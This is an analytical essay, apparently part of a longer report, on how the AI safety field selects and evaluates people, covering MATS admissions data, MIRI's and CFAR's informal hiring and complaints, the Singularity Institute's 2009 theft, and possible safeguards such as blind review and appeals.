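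Someone other than the mentor would have to judge the results. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) describes a way to do this for consultancies that wanted to take on alignment research. Each consultancy had two people spend three paid days working on a method for making an AI model forget things. Two researchers then scored the work independently, giving 40 per cent of the weight to technical correctness and 25 per cent to careful, repeatable experiments. At MATS, the graders shouldn't know whose work they are reading or how that person was admitted.

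The study would need about 194 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2. With the 57 to 71 fellows in each of the coding comparisons, MATS could reliably detect only correlations above about 0.33, and few hiring methods in any field predict performance better than that.

If MATS gave 20 places in each cohort to people chosen at random, reaching that number would take about ten cohorts. Mentors would also have to spend three months with people they hadn't picked, and some would surely refuse.

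A cheaper version would replace the fellowship with a short work trial. MATS could pick 200 applicants at random from those who pass the basic screen and pay each for three days of research. Their pay would total $192,000 at the rate MATS pays fellows, about $320 per working day, which is the same as ten fellowship stipends. The trial would show within months whether references, posts, papers or coding scores predict good work on a set task. It wouldn't show who can choose a good question and pursue it for a year, so MATS would still have to follow up on all 200 people later, including those it turned down.

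## Who gets in and who is kept out

Employers who stopped requiring degrees hoped to find able people whom universities had missed. In early 2022, some LessWrong users argued that MIRI had only replaced that requirement with a different obstacle, possibly a worse one.

### An argument about MIRI's job page

A commenter on another blog wondered why an organisation with plenty of money didn't just pay clever people high salaries to work on alignment. Someone then looked up MIRI's careers page, where MIRI recommended a path to becoming a research fellow. Candidates had to attend a research workshop before they applied. MIRI also suggested going to several meetings of a local discussion group and posting new ideas online.

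*Have You Tried Hiring People?*, a LessWrong post, reprinted the reactions. One commenter thought the page would mainly attract "naive young fanboys" who hoped that working for free might one day lead to a job. Another, in Britain, spent ten minutes looking for a workshop and found only a list of past ones, the last from 2018. The same commenter calculated that Terence Tao, a mathematician people kept suggesting MIRI hire, would have to drive six hours to the nearest discussion group.

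One LessWrong user defended the page by arguing that writing for the Alignment Forum had to be a lot easier than earning the several degrees that university departments require, which may take ten years. Others answered that the people MIRI most wanted already had those degrees. The forum also showed would-be contributors a notice that began "We accept very few new members" and advised them to post on LessWrong instead. A newcomer who took MIRI's advice therefore had to impress LessWrong's readers, then the forum's members, and then MIRI.

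The critics' best point was that people who fail to get hired this way may have few other employers to turn to. Many employers value a computer science degree, but one user complained that karma on the Alignment Forum qualified a person to work at "one (1) place: MIRI". If each employer who values a qualification has a 10 per cent chance of offering its holder a job, a person with ten such employers has about a 65 per cent chance of an offer (1 − 0.9¹⁰), compared with 10 per cent for a person with only one. Writing posts can therefore be riskier than doing a doctorate, even when it takes far less time.

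This was already a little unfair in 2022. Another user pointed out that Redwood Research, Anthropic and others were also hiring alignment researchers, and that none officially required applicants to be forum regulars. Good posts might still have impressed any of them.

Still, the risk put some people off. One user had enough savings for two years but decided not to try, because half a year of studying AI safety alone would leave a gap in their CV and they felt too beaten down by LessWrong to risk another rejection. A software engineer wrote posts on a problem MIRI had said it cared about, and the posts reached the Alignment Forum. MIRI took months to reply to the engineer and sent one dismissive sentence. The engineer found an ordinary software job in under a month.

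On the other side, a former MIRI employee who had helped with recruitment said that MIRI had few managers, so it wanted people who could find useful work for themselves. It also feared that people who came for the money might make MIRI better at getting grants than at reducing risk. The employee estimated that Buck Shlegeris had spent about a year of working time on recruitment and that the people MIRI hired had done about a year of work in return. If that is right, MIRI gained little more work than it put in, and to do better, a wider search would have had to find better people or use less of Shlegeris's time.

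The employee also remembered an email from someone who had just read *Superintelligence* and wanted to help. It was in the pile of applications that nobody was sure about. The applicant was lucky that this employee opened it, got excited and arranged an introduction to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which worked out.

### Degrees among MATS applicants

MATS says it looks for people the traditional routes overlook. But according to its own figures, its applicant pool became more academic between the sixth cohort, in 2024, and the ninth.

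| Education level | Sixth cohort | Seventh | Eighth | Ninth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No college | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Bachelor's | 44% | 38% | 36% | 35% |
| Master's | 32% | 34% | 33% | 36% |
| Doctoral | 20% | 24% | 27% | 28% |
| Completed applications | 1,184 | 878 | 1,454 | 1,296 |

The number of applicants at doctoral level rose from about 240 to 360, while the number with a bachelor's degree fell from about 520 to 450. Only 20 to 30 applicants each time had never been to college.

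This may be because MATS has become better known in universities, or because people without higher degrees have decided they had no chance. Another possible reason is that MATS has taken on more mentors who run machine-learning experiments, which many doctoral students already do. Whatever the reason, a program that ignored degrees would still be choosing almost entirely among graduates.

Figures for the people who got in are hard to compare with the table's figures for applicants. Of those MATS admitted for winter 2023–24, just before the sixth cohort, 48 per cent were still studying, 17 per cent had a master's degree and 10 per cent had a PhD. This group seems less academic than the applicants, but many of the students were probably working towards higher degrees, and the table may count such people at the level they were studying for.

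By the end of that winter's program, publication record was an obstacle for more than 60 per cent of the fellows, presumably to the jobs they wanted. Publishing a paper doesn't require a degree, but it is much easier with a supervisor, a laboratory and colleagues who have done it before. Employers who ask for papers instead of a doctorate may therefore hire many of the same people.

### Who refers whom

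Later in the LessWrong discussion, a reader noticed that three of MIRI's five senior leaders came from Ontario. MIRI's announcement had described one of them as a close friend of another from university, and the reader asked how much the friendship had counted in hiring them. This may not have been a bad way to choose, since old friends may know better than anyone how a person works, but people without friends at MIRI lacked that advantage.

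*The Cost of a Closed Loop*, an angry essay from 2026, makes a broader accusation. Its pseudonymous author designs AI products and wanted to use those skills to help animals. A hackathon led to a fellowship and then to a product that several groups asked the author to talk about. One AI safety organisation then rejected the author three times in nine months, described the product in its own fundraising material, and asked the author to volunteer as a graphic designer. People with similar backgrounds who had entered the field at the same time were teaching on programs that wouldn't take the author as a student.

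The author blames referrals, arguing that if people recommend their friends in a movement that is about 70 per cent male, men will keep vouching for men. The author gives one side of several events and names no organisations, so outsiders can't check the stories, though they can check the argument about numbers.

The essay takes the share of men, 71 per cent, from a survey of effective altruism. It gives no source for its other figure, that three out of four people refer candidates of their own gender. It then jokingly sets the effect as a maths problem. If m is the share of men among the people making referrals, and men and women are equally likely to stick to their own gender, the share of men among the people they refer is

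0.75m + 0.25(1 − m).

If m is 0.7, the answer is 0.6. Referrals would make the movement less male because the women in it would mostly refer women.

Referrals could maintain men's share of the field if men favoured men more strongly than women favoured women. Suppose 70 per cent of referrers are men, men refer other men 90 per cent of the time, and women refer other women 40 per cent of the time. Three quarters of all referrals are still to the same gender, but 81 per cent of the people referred are men. Men's share could also hold if employers relied mostly on men's referrals. If nine in ten trusted referees are men, 70 per cent of the people they refer will be men, even if both sexes refer their own gender three quarters of the time. The essay could be right about referrals, but its figure isn't enough to establish that without separate rates for men and women.

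The author also counted names on two organisations' websites. One listed 12 fellows, including two women. If 29 per cent of suitable candidates were women, a fair draw would produce two or fewer about 28 per cent of the time, so this is weak evidence. The other listed 31 technical staff, also including two women. Two or fewer would turn up in only about one in 450 such draws. But the author looked up that organisation because it had just rejected them, and women may be a smaller share of the people qualified for its technical jobs. If the share were 15 per cent (an invented figure), two or fewer would turn up about one time in seven, but something would already have kept women from qualifying.

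MATS, which uses an open application form, has better figures in *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* These figures cover people who stated their gender.

| Cohort | Women among applicants | Men chosen | Women chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seventh | 24% | 8.2% | 11.1% |
| Eighth | 27% | 7.0% | 5.3% |
| Ninth | 29% | 9.3% | 10.2% |
| Tenth | 31% | 8.3% | 7.0% |

Over the four cohorts, mentors chose 194 of 2,376 men (8.2 per cent) and 77 of 989 women (7.8 per cent). That gap could easily be chance, since its margin of error is about two percentage points either way. The share of men among applicants fell from 73 to 67 per cent.

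This counts against the idea that mentors at MATS strongly prefer men, though around four in ten applicants didn't state a gender. Equal rates are also fair only if the men and women who apply are equally good on average. If women need more confidence in their work before they apply, the women who apply will be better on average than the men, and mentors should choose them more often. The essay also mostly complained about opportunities that go to people somebody already knows, and MATS's figures have little bearing on that complaint.

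### Newcomers with twenty years' experience

Some people who struggle to get in are well qualified by ordinary standards. The forum user gergo (2025) talked to dozens of experienced professionals at conferences. gergo's *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles* reports that they tend to take an introductory course, decide to change career and apply for highly selective jobs. Employers then reject them early without explaining why, sometimes for posts more junior than the ones they have held.

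In gergo's view, many of them have the skills but lack "context". They don't know what the various organisations do, which books everyone has read, who the main figures are, or what people mean by a "crux" or "AI takeoff". One professional applied to be chief of staff at Open Philanthropy, failed in the first round and couldn't understand why. The applicant told gergo "Oh, I get it now" after going to an effective altruism conference.

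People can pick up context quite quickly, and gergo supplies a long reading list. Some of this context is useful, because someone who will run a program on AI risk ought to know what has already failed. But much of it shows only that a person has spent time with the right people, and a hospital manager from Leeds would have had no reason to acquire any of it.

Many paid roles in the movement are also filled without an open hiring round, 30 to 50 per cent by gergo's guess. That figure includes people who raise money for their own projects and volunteers who start getting paid, as well as private hiring. Conor Barnes replied that it depends heavily on seniority, and estimated over 80 per cent for senior hires and about 20 per cent for junior ones. If Barnes is right, people who apply only to advertised jobs miss most of the senior roles.

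For senior roles, gergo expected some managers to prefer a less experienced insider to an older professional who might argue with them about which risks matter most. In the replies, Geoffrey Miller reported often encountering prejudice against older people in effective altruism. Patrick Gruban, who had just turned 50, couldn't relate to this and had found people receptive, but had to learn how younger people in the community communicate.

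David Kristoffersson, who hires for a small AI safety and governance group, disagreed that candidates need to know the people, events or vocabulary. Kristoffersson wanted them to agree with some basic ideas, above all that AI risk is serious and that advanced AI may arrive fairly soon. Candidates should understand that AI could improve very fast, for example, but needn't have heard the phrase "takeoff speed". Kristoffersson thought AI safety groups had hired too much from their own circle, and warned job seekers that other managers might not share this view.

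MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* found that applicants' agreement with MATS about the order of AI risks predicted which of them mentors would want (AUC 0.65) better than how long they had been involved in AI safety (0.60) or how many kinds of activity they had tried (0.53). But applicants with a referee inside the field did far better than those without one, so knowing people still matters. MATS's scoring formula also gives less credit for research done in a distant field.

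Asking for agreement is easier to defend for some jobs than for others. A group that expects dangerous AI within five years can't sensibly put someone who expects it in fifty in charge of its strategy. An accountant or a security engineer could do excellent work for the same group without holding any view on the date. A researcher who has studied the arguments and rejects some of them might be especially well suited to finding their mistakes, yet could fail Kristoffersson's test as surely as someone who had never heard of them.

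### What it costs to try

Soares studied for nearly 500 hours while earning a salary at Google, which is about as much work as a full-time twelve-week fellowship. MATS pays its fellows a stipend, which helps people without savings accept a place. The stipend does much less to help them win one, because the posts, projects and references that impress mentors still mostly come from unpaid work in the evenings.

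MATS fellows also have to spend those months mainly in Berkeley or London, which is hard for anyone with small children or a job they can't leave. SPAR, a part-time research program, is remote. Ryan Kidd of MATS said in the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders* that SPAR accepted about 300 people in one recent round, roughly three times as many as MATS. But SPAR pays no stipends. A parent with a steady job may be able to do SPAR but not MATS, while someone with no job or savings may only be able to do MATS. A program that paid people to work part-time from home would suit both, but it would need money for the stipends.

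A slow reply can harm applicants abroad more than a rejection. *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here's what happened next* is by a programmer who was living in Russia and wanted to leave. MIRI rejected her application for an engineering job but sent a list of tasks that might lead it to reconsider, each about a week's work. She did one, unpaid, instead of applying to other American companies before that year's work visa deadline. The deadline passed before MIRI answered. Two months later, MIRI told her that the pandemic had disrupted its hiring and that it would get in touch when hiring resumed. By her account, it never did.

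Nobody had told her that MIRI could apply for such visas all year round, so she had hurried when she didn't need to. She found a machine-learning job in Germany, won a place in the American visa lottery, moved to the United States and got into MATS. Since MATS accepted her, MIRI may have missed a good engineer, though she guessed that MIRI no longer wanted engineers by then. People outside the United States who had less money or worse luck presumably gave up earlier, and most of them have not written about it.

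Language is another barrier. The field's forums and most of its applications are in English, and MATS's ban on AI-written applications rules out the kind of help that made foreign experts easier to recognise in the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues. The ban keeps out people who would have a machine do their thinking, and probably also a few who think well but write clumsy English. Letting applicants write in their own language and machine-translating their answers might help these good thinkers without helping people who would have a machine think for them, at least on questions where style doesn't matter.

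### Whether a wider entrance lowers the standard

Some people in the field worry instead about letting in too many people. Kidd, who wrote *AI safety undervalues founders* in late 2025, admitted that this concern didn't really make sense to him. If outreach attracts weak candidates, Kidd argued, grantmakers and programs like MATS can turn them away later. Most clever people work on something else, so a wider search needn't lower the average quality. Even if it did, the field might still gain more good work overall.

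Suppose 1,000 people apply to a program and 100 of them are strong. If the program's tests pass 60 per cent of the strong applicants and 5 per cent of the weak ones, it admits 60 strong people and 45 weak ones, so 57 per cent of those admitted are strong. Outreach then brings in another 1,000 applicants, of whom only 40 are strong. Across both groups, the same tests pass 84 strong applicants and 93 weak ones. The program admits 24 more strong applicants, as Kidd would expect, but their share of those admitted falls to 47 per cent.

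The tests would have to pass only about 3.4 per cent of the weak applicants, instead of 5, to get back to 57 per cent without losing any strong ones. Later filtering can therefore work, but only if it improves as the number of applicants grows. That usually takes more time from senior researchers, who are already the scarcest people in the field.

A critic who hires for Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, thought that the filters would get worse. The critic argued that rejected applicants who believe the field owes them a place learn what the judges look for and imitate it, and that some press the judges to lower the standard, as has happened at elite universities. If weak applicants in the example learned to pass 10 per cent of the time, 186 of them would get in, and strong applicants would make up only 31 per cent of those admitted.

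Kidd hadn't felt much pressure from rejected applicants and pointed out that MATS had become far more selective. The critic replied that the acceptance rate would be expected to fall if more people were trying to game the process. The critic thought it was "very very obvious" that the typical MATS participant had been getting worse for several cohorts, and that half of them couldn't explain by the end of the program why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd disagreed, saying that mentor ratings, job placements and coding scores had all kept rising.

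Mentors' scores support neither of them very well. According to MATS, the average stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from the sixth cohort to the ninth, though the mentors were not all the same. Someone who had attended both the fourth and eighth cohorts guessed that quality had fallen slightly, with more very impressive people in the earlier group but also more very incompetent ones. Most people in the eighth were very concerned about the risk of extinction, though some had hardly thought about it.

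Kidd and the critic were partly talking about different abilities. Kidd agreed that many newer mentors care mostly about whether a fellow can do research, usually in machine learning, and thought this was good. The critic cared little about extra machine-learning skill and wanted people who understood the danger. If mentors select for engineering, fellows as a group can get better at engineering and worse at strategy in the same year.

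One reader of the exchange, who was new to AI and had neither a PhD nor coding skills, found hardly any mentors at MATS who wanted people simply to think about intelligence, and felt unsure about applying. One mentor, who had noticed the same gap, wrote that fellows' careers benefit most from projects that outsiders can easily see and judge, even when a mentor would rather they spent the time thinking. For the latest cohort, this mentor picked people who seemed happy to think for the whole program without feeling much pressure to produce such projects.

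## Who answers when an informal judgement is wrong

When a mentor's praise gets a weak researcher hired, the new manager has to deal with it, and the mentor may never hear about the mistake. Probably nobody finds out when a mentor's doubts keep a good researcher out, because employers rarely follow the careers of people they turned down.

### What a formal judgement comes with

An American medical school keeps its students' marks, so anyone who doubts them later can see how they were earned. A student who fails can appeal, and Columbia University's *Medical Education Conflicts of Interest Policy for MD Program* lists an appeal process among its accreditation standards. A state board can take away a doctor's licence if she turns out to be dangerous, and a school that kept passing dangerous students would risk its accreditation.

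A private recommendation usually offers none of this. Suppose a senior researcher confuses a candidate with a co-author and remarks over lunch that the candidate needs a lot of supervision. A friend at another laboratory then drops the candidate from the shortlist there. Nobody has written anything down, and the candidate, who gets only a polite rejection, can't correct the mistake.

Universities do badly on some of these counts too. They can revoke degrees, but mostly do so for fraud, and a doctor who loses her licence normally keeps her degree. Few doctoral programs tell rejected applicants why they were turned down. Academic references are often just informal judgements put in writing. They are often confidential, and a professor who calls every student brilliant faces few consequences.

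The risk a referee takes by praising carelessly depends on how often anyone traces a bad hire back to them. As an illustration with invented numbers, a mentor might gain 1 from overpraising a weak fellow, through the fellow's gratitude and a better placement record, and lose 10 if an employer stopped trusting them. If employers trace one bad hire in twenty, the expected loss is 0.5, so the mentor still benefits from overpraising. Honesty is the better policy for the mentor only if employers trace more than one in ten.

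### How the Singularity Institute lost a fifth of its budget

In 2009 someone stole $118,803 from the Singularity Institute, which had a budget of $541,080 that year. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky called the theft a major failure of hiring, internal controls or both, and said he had seen no satisfactory public explanation from the institute. A LessWrong user reposted this part of his criticism as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*.

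A LessWrong commenter who knew something of the case said that only one contractor had the necessary access to the money, and that the controls on that access had obviously been too weak. By May 2012 the institute had won court judgments for much of the sum and was pursuing the rest. The theft is better evidence about the institute's controls than about its hiring, since nothing in these accounts indicates that it chose the contractor for forum posts.

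Better-established charities lose money this way too. KQED's *Local Nonprofits on List of Organizations Hit by Theft, Fraud* reports that the *Washington Post* found more than 1,000 American nonprofits that declared diversions of assets between 2008 and 2012, mostly through theft or embezzlement. They included a hospital and a ballet company.

Outsiders could learn about the institute's loss because American charities file a yearly tax return. *SIAI*, a LessWrong user's review of those returns, reports the theft, a total that was off by less than five dollars, and an opening balance for 2006 that was $70,179 too low. Later returns had the expected figures, so the low balance seemed to be a mistake in recording expenses. An outsider could check the returns without permission, but couldn't have checked the institute's opinion of a job applicant in the same way.

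### A beginner's guide to running a charity

The theft was only one sign of poor management. In a LessWrong comment replying to Karnofsky, Muehlhauser described other problems from before September 2011. The institute had no working donor database or strategic plan. Its staff kept no record of their work, hardly anyone tracked project costs, and it had ignored its accountant's recommendations. When Muehlhauser became director and phoned the institute's official advisers, most said nobody there had ever asked them for advice. He wrote that much of what the institute needed was in a *For Dummies* book about nonprofits. As an intern in April 2011, he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate.

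Another commenter, who had inside knowledge of the fellowship, offered a partial defence. Salamon had read beginners' books while running the program, but they were about managing people and being productive. Staff had also tried several times to write a strategy document, spending a total of between 400 and 1,800 hours, but abandoned each attempt because it was taking too long. The commenter thought that people who might have noticed the other problems were exhausted and hoped somebody else would catch them.

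The institute paid an accountant, whom it shared with two other charities, and people informally expected her to notice anything suspicious. Another credentialed employee might therefore have made no difference. The institute needed to make someone explicitly responsible for checking the accounts, and it needed a board that would ask whether that person had done so.

Yudkowsky wrote in the same discussion that he "didn't have the ability to run this organization, and knew this". He had hoped others would run it while he worked on theory and wrote the Sequences, but they hadn't succeeded either.

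The repairs began before Muehlhauser arrived. An employee who joined in December 2009 built what he called a "real" board, which met monthly from February 2010. She started monthly financial reports that December and helped cancel programs that cost more than they seemed worth. After September 2011 the institute consolidated its bank accounts and had three or four people check them regularly. It also tracked the cost of its main projects and published monthly progress reports. Hours after becoming director, Muehlhauser invited questions from LessWrong users and then answered them on video. He thought the changes showed that the organisation was finally reaching basic competence.

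### Whether informality caused the trouble or cured it

Critics of informal hiring can argue that the institute's reputation rested on ideas, and that people with good ideas ended up responsible for money and staff. An essay on decision theory doesn't show that its author can keep accounts, and Yudkowsky's admission fits this criticism well. However, the commenter who defended the staff believed that another of the institute's leaders had relied on skills from an earlier business career, so practical experience evidently didn't guarantee good bookkeeping either.

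Defenders of informal judgement can point to Muehlhauser, who fixed the problems. He had been an intern a few months earlier and had no management experience, so most boards would have rejected him on paper. One LessWrong user could think of hardly any established organisation that would have given control to someone with so little status.

This defence is less convincing because Muehlhauser mostly did what experts already recommended. An experienced charity manager would have known much of it on the first day, and might have set up the donor database years earlier. The institute got a good director in 2011 through informal hiring, but the job had also been done badly for about a decade under the same approach.

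Not everyone thought he was an improvement. One user complained that the institute had shifted influence from careful thinkers to people who got things done and made it look prettier.

Luck and money mattered as well. Yudkowsky first wrote that the institute's recent improvements had required more money than it had in earlier years, and Muehlhauser answered that staff records and a donor database cost very little. Yudkowsky then clarified that he meant donations had kept the institute going until it could hire Muehlhauser. With less patient donors, the institute might have closed in 2009 and would not now be cited as evidence that interns make good directors.

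Those donors were also the outsiders with the most power to punish bad management. In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser accepted that if a more effective and equally flexible group appeared, the institute should probably close and try to pass its donors and best people on to that group. He thought reform would be easier than starting again, but warned that better administration costs money and doesn't excite donors. Karnofsky's criticism was valuable partly because it gave donors a reason to care about administration.

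### Complaining about people you depend on

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which grew out of the institute, teaches reasoning skills and for some years also helped MIRI find recruits. In October 2021 a researcher who had worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 published *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* on LessWrong, and said they had not written sooner in large part because of fear. According to the post, senior people discouraged staff from revealing things that might harm either organisation's image. Someone in the community also told the researcher that expecting advanced AI later than Yudkowsky did meant claiming better judgement than his.

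The author suspected that MIRI wouldn't have given the job to someone more inclined to trust their own judgement over the organisation's. If that is right, an employer that hires people for agreeing with it also hires people who are unlikely to complain. But this was a guess, and nobody produced hiring records that could test it.

People who had worked at the two organisations disputed much of the post. The author said MIRI had told researchers not to ask each other about their projects. Someone who had worked there during almost the same years agreed that MIRI became more secretive, but couldn't recall being forbidden to know what a colleague was doing.

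A pseudonymous commenter then alleged that CFAR's junior staff could hardly avoid "debugging", conversations in which a colleague helps someone work on their habits and motives, while leaders could refuse it. A former head of CFAR replied that many staff hadn't experienced this, but that at least three people had been more or less forced into a lot of it, which the former head called clearly unacceptable. The former head rejected several other allegations but agreed that staff had felt pressure to defer to the former head's opinion, and admitted contributing to this by picking apart other people's views while keeping their own hidden.

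The former head also regretted using an exercise in emotional openness at recruiting workshops where some participants wanted jobs. The former head had come to think that such exercises can go badly wrong when people feel a need to please an observer who has power over them. Such an applicant can't easily refuse or complain afterwards.

Anonymity gave the commenter limited protection. The former head was fairly sure who it was, apologised for knowing, and promised not to tell anyone. In a small organisation, the details that make a complaint believable tend to identify the person making it. A CFAR colleague had asked for a firmer reply, because a misleading reply could unfairly damage everyone associated with CFAR. The request was reasonable, but it left the accused and the accuser arguing in front of an audience that could vote on both. The former head offered to supply staff email addresses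 to anyone trusted to run an anonymous survey. A survey would have been a better way to find out how common the problems were.

It wasn't even clear who was responsible for CFAR's hiring. The former MIRI employee who had disputed the secrecy blamed one leader for several bad choices, then corrected the comment because somebody else had been mainly in charge of hiring for years. If someone that close to CFAR didn't know who was responsible, a rejected applicant was unlikely to find out.

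On the Effective Altruism Forum, some people say they criticise organisations anonymously because they fear losing job opportunities. Others reply that most of those organisations tolerate even harsh criticism, and that retaliation is no worse than in other office jobs. It is hard to know who is right, because anyone frightened enough stays silent. But someone with skills that only a few employers want has more to lose by annoying one of them.

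### When the mentor is also the referee

MATS is much more organised than the early institute, but it gives mentors several kinds of power over the same person. A mentor chooses a fellow, guides the project, scores the fellow during the program, decides whether to endorse an extension and may later write a reference. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, the main mentor on each project in the stream run by Anthropic staff also has the most influence over decisions at key milestones and is the default person to ask for advice. Fellows from that stream often go on to work at Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI, so a mentor may also be a future employer.

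This makes sense because the mentor has seen more of the fellow's work than anyone else. A mentor who wants to hire the fellow also has a strong reason to judge accurately, since they will have to live with a mistake. Mentors are more tempted to exaggerate when the fellow is going to work for somebody else.

When one mentor decides a fellow's score, extension, reference and job, it is risky for the fellow to say that the mentor's favourite experiment is flawed. Suppose a blunt fellow has a 20 per cent chance of offending any given judge (an invented figure), and that an offended judge always decides against them. With one mentor deciding everything, the fellow has a 20 per cent chance of losing all four. If four independent judges each made one of the decisions, the chance of losing at least one would rise to 59 per cent, but the chance of losing all four would fall to 0.16 per cent (0.2⁴).

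An employer can also mistake one mentor's opinion for three pieces of evidence, because a high score, an endorsement and a warm letter may all come from the same mentor.

Medical schools try to separate these roles. Under the University of Arizona's *Policy on Societies Mentors Conflict of Interest and Student Performance Assessment*, mentors may not give final grades to their own mentees in one of the main courses. Columbia University requires staff to recuse themselves in cases involving students they advise, mentor, have treated or are related to. At the University of Wisconsin–Madison, members of student committees confirm in writing every year that they have read the conflict-of-interest agreement.

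MATS would struggle to copy all of this, because in a narrow research area the mentor may be the only available person who understands the project. But the mentor could describe what the fellow did, and somebody else could give the mark.

### Which safeguards would have helped

Some safeguards already exist in AI safety, mostly at MATS. The last column gives the mistake that each could plausibly have caught.

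| Safeguard | Present use | What it could have caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published selection criteria | MATS has published its summer 2026 scoring formula | A discount for outsiders that applicants didn't know about |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | MATS considers conflicts among the advisers who rate mentors | An adviser favouring a friend |
| Written evaluations | Mentors score fellows, but a standard testimonial for employers is only a proposal | Praise that the mentor can't support with examples |
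| Outside reviewers | Reviewers assess work for MATS extensions without knowing whose it is | A mentor overrating a fellow |
| Feedback and appeals | MATS takes complaints at three levels | A misread application, if applicants could appeal |
| Several people checking the accounts | The Singularity Institute, by 2012 | The theft, or at least its size |

The blind review for extensions protects employers better than it protects fellows. It can stop a mentor from pushing through weak work, but it can't help a fellow whose mentor refuses to endorse them. MATS could fix this by letting reviewers consider projects that the mentor hasn't endorsed.

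A MATS fellow can complain without going through their mentor. MATS has one feedback form that all its staff can read, one for its two co-executive directors, and one that only the board sees. Medical schools do something similar, and UMass Chan's *Appropriate Treatment of Learners Policy* (2023) names an office and an officer responsible for the school's complaints policy. But MATS has only slightly more fellows than mentors, so a mentor who heard about a complaint could probably guess who made it.

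Mentors can also be penalized for poor mentoring. For winter 2024–25, MATS used ratings from past fellows and its own research managers to decide how many fellows returning mentors would get. This is one of the few penalties in the field for the people who make the judgements, though it applies to poor supervision, not inflated references.

The advisers who rate mentors don't answer to anyone outside MATS for individual ratings. The LessWrong reader who asked for their names wanted "concrete points of accountability" and noted that anonymous peer review is fairly recent in the history of science. MATS has since named some advisers but keeps their individual ratings private. That seems a fair compromise, since outsiders can now look for shared employers or interests without every low rating becoming a public quarrel.

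Rejected applicants have the least protection. *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here’s what happened next* is a programmer's public account, written after quieter complaints had achieved little or nothing. Her earlier post, *Is MIRI actually hiring and does Buck Shlegeris still work there*, describes applying again and getting an automated reply from Shlegeris, who had apparently already left. A board member answered her on the forum, but not as an official spokesperson. One reader suggested that MIRI keep a shared list of applications, each with a named person responsible, and reassign them when somebody leaves. This would have taken almost no effort and would probably have caught the mistake.

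MATS doesn't mention an appeals process in its information for applicants. About 2,080 people applied for summer 2026 without getting an initial offer. If a tenth of them appealed and each appeal took half an hour, MATS would need about 104 hours, or two and a half weeks of one person's time. Most appeals would presumably fail. But mentors had wanted eight of the fourteen Nanda trainees whom the central assessment rejected, so a second review can change the result.

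MATS could start by showing empirical-track applicants their marks. If the AI model that marks applications has overlooked a paper or confused one job with another, the applicant is most likely to notice. Some applicants would use the marks to work out what to write next time, which is a reason to limit appeals to factual errors.
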